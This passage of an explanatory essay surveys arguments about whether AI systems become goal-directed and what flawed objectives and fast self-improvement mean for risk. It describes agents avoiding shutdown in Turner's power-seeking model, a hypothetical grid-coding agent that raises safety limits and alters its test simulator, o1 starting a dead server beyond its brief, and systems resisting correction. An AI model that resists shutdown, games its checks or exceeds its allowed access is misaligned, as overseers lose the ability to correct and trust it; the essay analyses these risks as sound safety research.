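Training might push a system towards coherent, goal-directed behaviour. Suppose a company trains a trading system and scores it on its balance at the end of the day. Versions that trade in circles finish with less money, so training weeds them out. This is a good defence of the coherence argument, but it makes the conclusion depend mostly on the scoring rule.

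*There are no coherence theorems* disputes a different condition, that an agent can compare every pair of options. Someone might have no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still have none after the Paris job gains a small pay rise. The two jobs can't have been exactly equal for them, or the rise would have settled the choice. A trader could try to move an agent like this from the better-paid Paris job to Rome, and then from Rome to the worse-paid Paris job. The agent can avoid this exploitation by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up, and it can do so without maximising any single utility function. A system with a similar lack of preference between running and being shut down might have no reason to give anything up to keep running. A commenter on the essay replies that the theorems are real and that critics need a stronger case against the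 condition.

### Training for results

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, analyses how training could produce goals in an AI system. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Training searches for network settings that earn good scores. The resulting network may only follow fixed rules, or it may itself be an optimiser with its own objective. The paper calls a network that is an optimiser a mesa-optimiser, and its objective can differ from the training objective.

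A network that has to solve one maze can memorise the turns. To solve a million different mazes this way, it would need to store an enormous number of turns, which would be useless in a new maze. A short search procedure works in all of them. Varied and difficult tasks therefore favour learned search, but Hubinger and colleagues left open how often ordinary training produces it. A network may get by with a large collection of rules of thumb, and a learned search might cover only moves within a puzzle, not actions that affect people.

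In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue more broadly that training a system to succeed at hard enough tasks tends to make it "want" things. *Resources for Chapter 3*, in the book's online supplement, explains that "want" refers only to outward behaviour. A system wants something in this sense if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. The argument doesn't depend on finding a search procedure inside the network.

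Another part of the supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, builds up to the claim from simple cases. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in most weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater indefinitely because it cannot learn that the heater is having no effect on the reading. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre saw similar behaviour in a digger wasp, which left a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checked inside. He reported moving the cricket a few inches away forty times, and each time she dragged it back and checked the burrow again. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the check after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. A driver who has learned a street map can do better still, because she can plan a route between places she has never visited, which a driver who has only memorised a list of turns cannot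 do.

Each of these steps improves performance, so a process that selects for performance will tend to favour them. Even small amounts of prediction and planning help, so goal-directed behaviour can emerge gradually. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts the book's main example from a real system. OpenAI asked its o1 model to break into computer systems and retrieve files, but one server had not started because of a programming mistake. The model found an open port, started the server itself and completed the challenge, although nobody had trained or asked it to do so in that way.

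The o1 example is good evidence of persistence within a task, but much weaker evidence that the model had an aim that would outlast the task. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book, accepts that a sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. Whether they should depends on what they are trying to predict. Someone who assumed that o1 was trying to get the files could have predicted that it would look for a way round the dead server, but could not have predicted from that assumption what o1 would do without a task.

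A related objection is that a system could be able to plan without tending to pursue any goal. A navigation app can find the quickest route to any address without favouring any destination. Similarly, a system might be excellent at working out which actions would produce the most X or the most Y without acting to bring about either.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the app only solves a problem people have already set up, using a map they have already drawn. A system that had to cure a disease might need to decide what to learn, design its own experiments and try something else when they failed. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they argue that this kind of initiative is part of the ability to solve hard problems. They are less sure which particular problems require it. A few simple drug discoveries might cure Alzheimer's disease, and cancer seems likelier to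 require a strategic system, but they say it is hard to be certain. They are most confident that ageing would require one. Nobody has a good way to tell in advance which tasks require this kind of initiative.

Soares made the connection earlier, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), and added that a system trained towards a target need not want that target in particular. The book's supplement gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, any of which could get the barn painted. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses similar reasoning in its behavioural selection model. Its example is a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests it passes with a score from another model. To predict which patterns of thinking training will favour, a researcher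 first works out which actions each pattern would choose. Patterns that choose the same actions throughout training earn the same reward, so training can leave a misgeneralised goal in place.

The selection argument connects capability to divergence more closely than the money pump argument does. If it is right, the training that makes a system more capable also gives it aims, and good performance is weak evidence of what those aims are.

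### What most reward functions have in common

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues studied what an agent would do if it already had a goal and pursued it perfectly. They used mathematical models in which an agent moves between states that each carry a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

In a simple example, a robot first chooses whether to shut down or stay on. Shutting down leads to one final state, Off. Staying on leads to a second choice between two final states, Lab and Library. The example assigns the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three final states in every possible order, and assumes that the robot is patient enough that the extra step doesn't affect its choice.

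| Off | Lab | Library | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, whichever three different numbers are used. Most ways of rearranging any proposed rewards among the states favour staying on, so the argument does not need to assume that the robot's goals are random.

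The theorem generalises this to any choice between two moves where the options after the first include a relabelled copy of every option after the second. For any reward function, at least half of the ways of rearranging its rewards make the first move optimal. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged across many reward functions. If each reward in the example is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the average at Off is 1/2. At the junction it is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, and with nine places to choose from it would be 9/10.

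The tendency to keep options open is strongest in agents that plan for the long term. If every extra step halves the value of a reward, the robot should stay on in only two of the six cases. A reward of 3 reached through the junction is then worth 1.5, less than the 2 it can get by shutting down at once.

We can conclude less from the theorem about trained systems. Training uses reward to adjust a network, but the network may not find the optimal policy or learn reward as its goal. Developers also choose rewards deliberately, and could give Off a high reward because they want the robot to shut down when asked. If the robot never faced a choice about shutdown in training, its rewards did not directly depend on how it would make that choice.

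In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that a similar argument applies to decision procedures that are far from optimal, as long as changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. The argument therefore depends much less on perfect play. But it is still only about how many settings favour power, and nobody knows how likely training is to reach those settings.

### Agents that people ask for

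Developers may also build goal-directed systems on purpose, because customers want them. Someone who orders software doesn't want to approve every line of code, and a system that can work alone for a week is worth more than one that needs a new instruction every ten minutes. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* quotes a model of AI risk that includes strong incentives to build agents that plan.

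In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) divides agency into six components, rejecting the idea that a utility function captures what matters about it.

- **Self-awareness:** the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- **Planning:** it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
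- **Scale:** its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- **Coherence:** it is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it changes its plans when circumstances change.

A system can have more of one component than another. An agent working on a month-long software project needs planning, flexibility, and enough coherence not to undo its earlier work. It also needs some consequentialism, because the aim is to produce working software. It needs little scale, because the customer has no use for an agent that cares about what happens after the project ends. An agent that ran a whole company for its owner would need much more scale.

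Demand could therefore produce quite capable agents without the long-term aims that make the classic argument frightening. Competition may still push developers to loosen the limits on agents' tasks, because every limit leaves work for a person. The share of research that Claude "leads" at Anthropic has grown rapidly, which shows how quickly a developer may hand over larger tasks when systems can do them. That share measures how people use Claude, not what goals it pursues.

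Demand for agents also doesn't explain why their goals would diverge from human intent. Ngo distinguishes the objective designers have in mind from the goals an agent itself has, and customers who pay for agents want the two to match. Divergence requires some other failure, such as a misspecified objective or a misgeneralised goal. But either failure can do more damage before anyone notices it if the system acts for weeks with little supervision.

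### Capability spread across many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues that much of the discussion wrongly treats advanced AI as the mind of a single rational agent. He proposes looking instead at the tasks AI systems perform and the research and development that produces them. In his workshop slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he argues that research and development consists of many tasks that people can automate, and that automating them improves AI technology, which makes further automation possible. Eventually, on this account, AI services can do anything people want done, including developing new services.

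Kaj Sotala (2020) defines a service in this sense as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translation system would count. It would need detailed knowledge of history, engineering and science, but it could still do nothing except translate the next document.

If Drexler is right, an intelligence explosion could happen without any system that improves itself or has plans for the future. Some AI services would be agents, but progress would not depend on them. He also uses the orthogonality thesis to challenge the usual argument for instrumental convergence, reasoning that if a system of any intelligence can have almost any goal, it can have a bounded goal that gives it no reason to gather resources without limit.

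The main doubt is whether people would be content with such services. Drexler claims that general agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services provide, and that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. That may be true for the economy as a whole but not for individuals. An investor might pay a great deal for an agent that could earn money in whatever way it found, with almost no supervision. Separate services could be combined to provide the same abilities, but somebody would have to choose and connect them, which is the work the investor wants to avoid.

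Drexler accepts that services could help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also calls for further study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a system of services. The coordinated break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that such emergence is a serious problem, because dividing work among many systems prevents a unified agent only if the systems don't combine their efforts.

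In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted the world of 2023 "quite well", although language models differed greatly from what he had expected. Anthropic's research process in 2026 partly fits the model, because many systems do separate pieces of work and people still supervise. But the pieces are getting larger, and a system that completes most of a task from a high-level prompt has more of Ngo's components than a translation program does.

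Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, traces our intuitions about motives to biology. Every intelligence we have known came from evolution, which selects for survival, while AI training selects for performance on tasks. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, similarly argues that "goal" means one thing for evolved creatures, which have lasting drives and an impulse to preserve themselves, and another for digital systems, which have narrow targets that depend on context and will sit idle for ever if nobody asks them anything.

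This is a strong objection to the assumption that an AI would fear death, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which requires only that training select for success. A system could be idle until someone gave it a task and then pursue the task stubbornly for months. Whether it would do so against its users' wishes is a separate question, which its lack of an evolved survival instinct doesn't settle.

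### Smarter and less consistent

The hot mess theory, proposed by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), predicts nearly the opposite of the coherence argument. It holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. People, for example, are much more intelligent than other animals, yet they contradict themselves, change their aims and sabotage their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein argues that pursuing only one well-defined goal is a severe constraint, which becomes harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

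He tested the idea by asking colleagues with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning for their judgements. Four people listed 60 entities, which included machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people ranked all of them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which he explained partly as how well a single fixed utility function could account for an entity's behaviour. One person had two roles, so 14 took part. He did not tell them his hypothesis, and nobody ranked the entities by both qualities.

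Within each group (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), the entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. The models also ranked as much less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence.

The result is suggestive at most, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the study a pilot. His raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. People may also mistake plans they don't understand for inconsistency. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because we understand less of what it does. A superhuman system with a well-hidden plan could look incoherent for the same reason.

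Even if AI systems become less coherent as they become more capable, they may still become more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that the capability an agent brings to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies half of it brings 50 to its goal, while a successor with a capability of 1,000 that applies only a fifth brings 200. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* makes a related criticism, that the important question is how much influence a system has on its surroundings. For example, a government with contradictory policies can still build a dam that floods a valley.

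Sohl-Dickstein's theory makes one hopeful prediction, that an incoherent system would make visible mistakes at every stage of development. Its harms would be more like industrial accidents. A coherent system with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, might cooperate until the difference mattered and then turn on people without warning. He suggests that if intelligence and coherence begin to rise together, it would be a warning sign that people should worry more about this kind of failure. Researchers at Anthropic have since moved from surveys to measuring incoherence in language models.

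### What each account predicts

Several of these accounts could be true at once. For example, companies might sell narrow services for most purposes and agents for a few, and training might make those agents persistent but erratic. But the accounts differ in what they predict as systems become more capable, and in what evidence would count against them.

| Account | Prediction as capability rises | Evidence against it |
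|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Systems that care about outcomes drop preferences that conflict, and their behaviour fits a single goal better. | Highly capable systems keep costly inconsistencies that they could easily repair. |
| Selection in training | Systems that succeed at longer and harder tasks become more persistent, sometimes towards aims their developers did not intend. | Systems solve very hard, open-ended problems but drop any aim as soon as someone asks. |
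| Optimal policies and power | Systems that plan further ahead more often keep options open and avoid shutdown. | Systems that plan far ahead show no such tendency when the training reward leaves the choice open. |
| Demand | Developers build more agents for long tasks as the agents become more reliable, and supervise each step less. | Customers prefer narrow tools even when reliable agents are available and cheap. |
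| Drexler's services model | AI research speeds up through many bounded systems, and no unified agent is necessary. | General agents outcompete collections of services, or separate services begin to act as one agent. |
| Sohl-Dickstein's conjecture | Failures become less consistent and fit any single goal less well. | Intelligence and coherence rise together. |

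## What formal models show about flawed objectives and about speed

Suppose an AI system pursues an objective that is slightly wrong, however it acquired that objective. Mathematical models can show what happens to people as the system gets better at pursuing it, and how quickly the system might improve. Most models address only one of these questions. Models of flawed objectives rarely include AI research, and models of growth usually leave out goals.

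### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, exam marks may be a fair guide to what pupils know until someone rewards schools for high marks.

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classified and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) summarises. Selecting on a measure partly selects for luck, so a university that admits the top scorer out of a thousand applicants gets someone who was probably having a good day. Selection also leads to extremes where the usual relationship between the measure and its target no longer holds. Ordinary pupils with higher marks tend to know more, but among those with nearly full marks the remaining differences may reflect handwriting. Some ways of raising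 the measure bypass what it stands for, as when a teacher hands out the answers. Other people also adapt to the measure, for instance by cheating.

Harder selection doesn't have the same effect in all of these cases. If knowledge and luck contribute equally to the spread of marks and both follow a bell curve, about half of the winner's lead over the average is luck. But the winner out of a million applicants still knows more, on average, than the winner out of a hundred. It is more worrying when pushing up the measure damages something else that people value.

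### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose objective includes only some of the things people care about. Suppose a person values two goods, x and y, and starts with 100 units of resources, 50 in each. The true value of a division is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and running out of either good is disastrous. The system's objective is x alone. Its capability is the share of y's 50 units that it has learned to convert into x.

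| Share of y converted | x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 75 | 25 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 95 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 99% | 99.5 | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The objective has the same error in every row, the omission of y, but the harm grows as more of y is converted. Converting the first half of y raises the proxy by 25 and lowers the true value by 0.3. Going from 90% to 99% converted raises the proxy by only 4.5 and lowers the true value by 2.3. At 99.9%, the true value is 1.6, and it falls without limit as y approaches zero.

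This example starts from the best possible division, so every change does harm. If the person starts with 20 units of x and 80 of y, pursuing the same flawed objective helps at first. The true value rises from 7.4 to 7.8 as the division becomes even, falls back to 7.4 when x reaches 80, and keeps falling. Someone who saw only the early gains would conclude that the objective was fine.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a model of a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the objective. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. Overall value rises, levels off and then drops, and it eventually drops whichever two of the four the designers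 include. Researchers have since measured curves of this shape in trained language models.

The general result covers any number of attributes that people value, when the objective includes only some of them. It assumes that people always prefer more of each attribute and that resources are limited, so that beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The system keeps improving its score as far as the limits allow, by any method. If the world then settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its minimum, because if one were above its minimum, the system could still convert a little more of it into something that raises the score.

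A minimum need not be a disaster, so the main theorem adds two conditions. The first is that, for any level of value, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set, so pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Given some technical assumptions, this condition holds when each further unit of an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it requires. The second is that a missing attribute can fall far enough. Under both conditions, for any level of well-being, however low, a sufficiently low minimum for the missing attribute guarantees that optimisation will eventually take people below that level.

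The proof does not depend on how the objective came to be incomplete, so it applies to both misspecified objectives and misgeneralised goals. But it assumes that the system pursues them to the limit, which a trained system may not do.

### When the loss is limited or disappears

Changing the example slightly gives a much milder result. Suppose the true value is √x + √y. Extra units are still worth less and less, but running out of y now causes only a limited loss. As the system converts 0, 50, 90 and 99% of y, the true value goes from 14.1 to 13.7, 12.0 and 10.7. With no y left it is 10, about 29% below the start, and it cannot fall further. This violates the theorem's condition that a missing attribute can fall far enough. The logarithm is the better model if y is food, but the square root may be closer if y is the range of breakfast cereals in the shops.

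The assumption of a fixed budget could also fail, since people build capable AI partly to produce more. If the system spends everything on x but also doubles the budget to 200, the true value in the square-root case is √200, or about 14.1, the same as at the start. With any larger budget, the person is better off than at the start, even though the objective still ignores y. They would still get more from an even split, which would be worth 20 with a budget of 200.

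Growth can compensate in the logarithmic case too. If the system leaves y half a per cent of the total, a budget of about 709 units brings the person back to the starting value, but no budget is large enough if it leaves y nothing. Greater capability can therefore both create wealth and divert it, and a theorem that assumes a fixed budget covers only the diversion.

Sienicki and Sienicki also show that if the error in a score is bounded across all available plans, harder optimisation cannot push the loss past a fixed limit. Suppose every plan's score is within 3 points of its true value, and the best plan is truly worth 90. That plan scores at least 87, so the highest-scoring plan also scores at least 87 and is truly worth at least 84. Choosing the highest-scoring plan therefore loses at most 6 points, twice the largest possible error.

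The logarithmic example has no such bound, because the true value falls without limit as y runs out while the proxy can never exceed 100. A fixed flaw does more harm under stronger optimisation when the system reaches plans for which the objective is badly wrong. Developers usually test an objective on plans that existing systems produce, so it can pass every test and still be badly wrong for plans that only a more capable system would find.

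### How much a safe objective would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a developer would have to put into an objective to solve the problem. They consider fixed objectives that judge only outcomes. These appeal to designers, who can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, whereas a system that just imitates people can learn only what people already do.

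The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two agents that know nothing about human preferences. One also knows nothing about the world, so it in effect acts at random. If it controls a humanoid robot, the robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other understands the world extremely well and maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images, so it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two agents' results. Under the paper's conditions, the danger comes from competence, since random behaviour is safe.

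One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its objective depends on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most cuts happen when a sensor reading exceeds a limit and a safety device shuts down part of the grid, so the agent raises the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Engineers could rule out both tricks after seeing them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

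Their theorem shows that a safe objective must contain at least D/a bits of information about human preferences. D grows as good outcomes become rarer among those that a capable system might produce if it pursued an arbitrary objective. The quantity a is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. A lower a raises the bound because a description of one good outcome doesn't help if that outcome turns out to be impossible, so the designer in effect needs a long list of alternatives.

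The bound can be huge or manageable, depending on numbers nobody has measured. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and the paper's measure of how well an arbitrary objective would do is 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the designer has to supply about 4 billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. Marklund and colleagues envision far larger quantities, suggesting that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

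The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent. A system that had learned that people dislike a blackout in Leeds could not infer whether they would mind one in York. Real systems generalise much better. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to grouped outcomes, where a system can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the bound would probably stay very large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The case for catastrophe depends heavily on this point, because the designer doesn't need the list if a modest amount of human feedback teaches a system what people would think of situations nobody has described to it.

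The paper also proves a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' law. If some of the default ways of acting are better than others, then however little information the designer can supply, there is some objective that improves on the starting point when combined with a limited amount of optimisation pressure. AI companies already limit this pressure by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour in later training, and by stopping training early. The theorem shows that a good stopping point exists, but not how to find it. In the example that starts with 20 units of x and 80 of y, the best place to stop is an even division, but only someone who already knew the true value could work that out.

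### Growth equations and the time per generation

The faster a system's capability grows, the sooner it reaches the harmful part of such a curve. Many models of recursive self-improvement start from the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A measures AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, k is a constant, and p sets how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. The table shows how long capability takes to multiply by 10, 100 and 1,000 when A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

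| Exponent p | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 years | 18 years | 61 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 0.9 years | 0.99 years | 0.999 years |

When p is 1, growth is exponential and each tenfold increase takes equally long. When p is below 1, each tenfold increase takes longer than the last. When p is 2, capability passes every finite level before the end of the first year, so the graph has a vertical asymptote, a line it keeps approaching but never reaches. This equation gives a vertical asymptote whenever p is above 1.

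Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. An equation can describe much of the growth in capability and still fail before the asymptote, just as exponential growth describes an animal population until food runs short. He also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. For instance, if dA/dt = A log A, capability (A) grows as an exponential of an exponential but is finite at every date.

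Such cases are a narrow exception in smooth equations. Ord's main result, from August 2026, is that they become normal once a model includes the time each round of improvement takes. In a smooth equation, every gain feeds back into research at once. In practice, someone has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time. He proves that an asymptote requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and that the gains must also add up without limit.

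In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. If AI does the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year because the AI researchers now run twice as fast. The third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if each generation of computers takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount of speed, so speed cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains are.

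The size of the gains has surprisingly little effect on whether there is an asymptote, where capability grows without limit in a finite time. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if capability grows astronomically with every generation. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, the total time is finite, and there is an asymptote even if each generation adds less than the one before, say 1/n.

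The absence of an asymptote provides little reassurance about safety. If each generation takes three months and multiplies capability by ten, capability still grows ten-thousandfold in a year. Ord expects generation times to fall as AI takes over more of the work and then to reach a floor. He finds it plausible that growth would be faster than exponential while generation times are falling, then exponential at a much faster rate than today's, and would level off as it approaches some limit. That limit could be well short of perfect intelligence, for example because no data exist from which a system could learn certain skills.

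These models do not specify what A measures. Chess programs appear to improve steadily on the Elo rating scale, but exponentially if we count their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, because the Elo scale is a logarithm of those odds. The choice of scale can therefore affect whether growth is faster than exponential. It has less effect on whether growth has an asymptote, because a quantity and its logarithm grow without limit together. But no finite set of data can establish an asymptote or rule one out, since growth can always slow down or speed up beyond the measured range.

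### Estimates for AI research

Chan and colleagues apply a version of the smooth equation to AI research, where A is the quality of AI software. They assume that AI systems do all the research and that the supply of computing power hardly changes. They estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level systems cost as much to run as today's systems do.

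The progress such a workforce could make depends on two parameters. The parameter λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If the effective workforce grows in proportion to A, the exponent p in the growth equation is 1 + λ − β. Economists often report the ratio r = λ/β instead, which they call the returns to research effort. In the long run, each doubling of the research workforce brings r doublings of software quality. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because p is then also above 1, and gradually slows when r is below 1.

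Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate r for three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates, which Chan and colleagues report, range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model is right, are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three include values at which progress would slow down.

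Chan and colleagues use the averages across the subfields, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, to work out how fast progress could accelerate. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, quality has to double about 8.5 times. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

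This result depends on λ as well as r. The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones's work on growth, in which λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. An average λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, the tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r drops to 0.99 and progress doesn't accelerate. The historical data would probably not support changing one parameter without the other, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on separating λ from β correctly.

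Ord's result suggests another weakness in the calculation, in which the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. A large training run currently takes three months or more, so to keep up, developers would have to improve systems without retraining them from scratch, make training much shorter, or get several doublings out of each new system. Chan and colleagues mention the first two and say it is unclear how far they can go. If training runs stay as long as they are, a tenfold pace might still arrive, but probably later than 17 months after full automation.

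Diminishing returns are the oldest objection to forecasts of this kind. Steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required more and more researchers, because the easier discoveries come first. David Thorstad doubts that returns on design ability would last long enough for an explosion, which in these terms means he doubts that r would stay above 1. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, since software cannot improve indefinitely on the same machines, but they don't know how much progress would come first. If r fell below 1 after three doublings, the pace would have risen to only a little over twice its starting level.

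A shortage of computing power may be a stronger objection, because AI researchers need computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined whether such a shortage would prevent an explosion, and found that it depends on how large the experiments have to be. If they must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. More efficient software would not solve this by itself, because it reduces the computing power a given experiment needs but makes the largest runs more ambitious in the same proportion. If small experiments reliably predict what will work at large scale, the shortage is a much weaker obstacle. Researchers have made such predictions successfully in some cases, but some improvements show their full benefit only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings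 large gains when trained with a great deal of computing power but relatively small ones with less.

The historical estimates of r may be too high, because they come from years in which computing power grew very fast, and some of the progress attributed to ideas may have come from bigger machines. They could also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run and the possibility that one brilliant researcher can do what a million mediocre ones cannot. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting the people who published papers. Support for the growth models comes from economies that grew by a few per cent a year, which is a poor test of what happens when growth is many times faster. On present evidence, a tenfold pace is a serious possibility after full automation, but nobody can give it a precise date or probability.

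### The time it takes to correct a mistake

A flawed objective can do more harm in a faster system because people have less time to notice the problem and change the objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can give the system a new objective, or switch it off, at regular intervals. They find that these interventions can guarantee steady improvement if the system does not waste resources, each new objective covers the attributes that currently matter most to people, and the system changes the world slowly enough relative to the length of the intervals.

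The logarithmic example shows why the last condition matters. Suppose the person starts with 20 units of x and 80 of y and checks once a week. If the system converts one unit of y into x each day, x is 48 after four weeks and 55 after five. The person sees that the division has just passed the best point and tells the system to stop, having lost almost nothing. If the system converts ten units a day, x is 90 and y is 10 at the first check, and the true value has already dropped from 7.4 to 6.8. On the eighth day, y would run out.

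The objective and its flaw are the same in both cases. In this model, speed lets an existing divergence from human intent do more harm before anyone corrects it, but it doesn't cause the divergence. The guarantee also requires the system to let people change its objective. If the system resisted correction, as the arguments from instrumental convergence predict, the guarantee would fail even at slow speeds.

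We can make a similar calculation for AI research as a whole. Suppose that developers need three months to find and fix a flaw in a system's goals. If AI advanced at ten times its present pace, it would make 30 months' worth of today's progress in that time. The flawed system could by then have helped to build several successors, which might have inherited the flaw.

Safety work might speed up as well. If AI makes all of it ten times faster, the fix takes about nine days, and only three months' worth of progress happens in that time, the same as today. But some of the work may not speed up. Suppose two of the three months are technical work, which becomes ten times faster, and the third is spent watching how people use the system and deciding what to do. The fix then takes 1.2 months, and a year's worth of progress happens in that time.

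| Pace of AI progress | Speed of safety work | Time to fix the flaw | Progress meanwhile, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | Today's | 3 months | 3 months |
| 10 times faster | Today's | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 10 times faster | Two-thirds of it 10 times faster | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 10 times faster | All of it 10 times faster | 9 days | 3 months |

Which row is most realistic depends on how well AI can do safety research. AI agents improve fastest at tasks where they can immediately see whether an attempt worked. Researchers can measure better coding with tests, but they may not be able to tell that a system's goals have improved until it faces an unfamiliar situation. This gives capability research an advantage, and Ord thinks recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction. But Chan and colleagues report that AI systems,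 without human help, have already found better solutions than human experts to one problem in safety research.

Equal acceleration would still leave problems. If new flaws appear at a constant rate per unit of progress, developers would face ten times as many each year. Governments, courts and the public would also have nine days to react instead of the current three months, unless AI speeds up their work too.

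Sienicki and Sienicki define the capability-control gap as the AI capability that needs controlling minus the capacity of people and safeguards to control it. The gap widens when capability grows more than control does. They stress that the two quantities have no common scale, so the gap can help organise questions but cannot yet be measured.

Equal growth in capability and safeguards is reassuring only if the safeguards were adequate to begin with, and its effect also depends on whether growth is measured in absolute or proportional terms. Suppose that a system's capability requires 60 units of control and its safeguards provide 50. If both rise by 10 units, the gap stays at 10 and people still cannot adequately control the system. If both double, the gap grows to 20.

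Sienicki and Sienicki also observe that a slow response doesn't widen the gap by itself. Existing restrictions may already cover what a new system can do, and a developer can hold the system back until better safeguards are ready. In the calculation above, a developer that stopped all capability research during each three-month repair would make no capability progress during the repair, however fast its research normally moved. But even one repair a year would take up a quarter of its research time, and at the tenfold pace it might fall two and a half years' worth of progress behind a competitor that did not stop.

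## The comparison with human evolution

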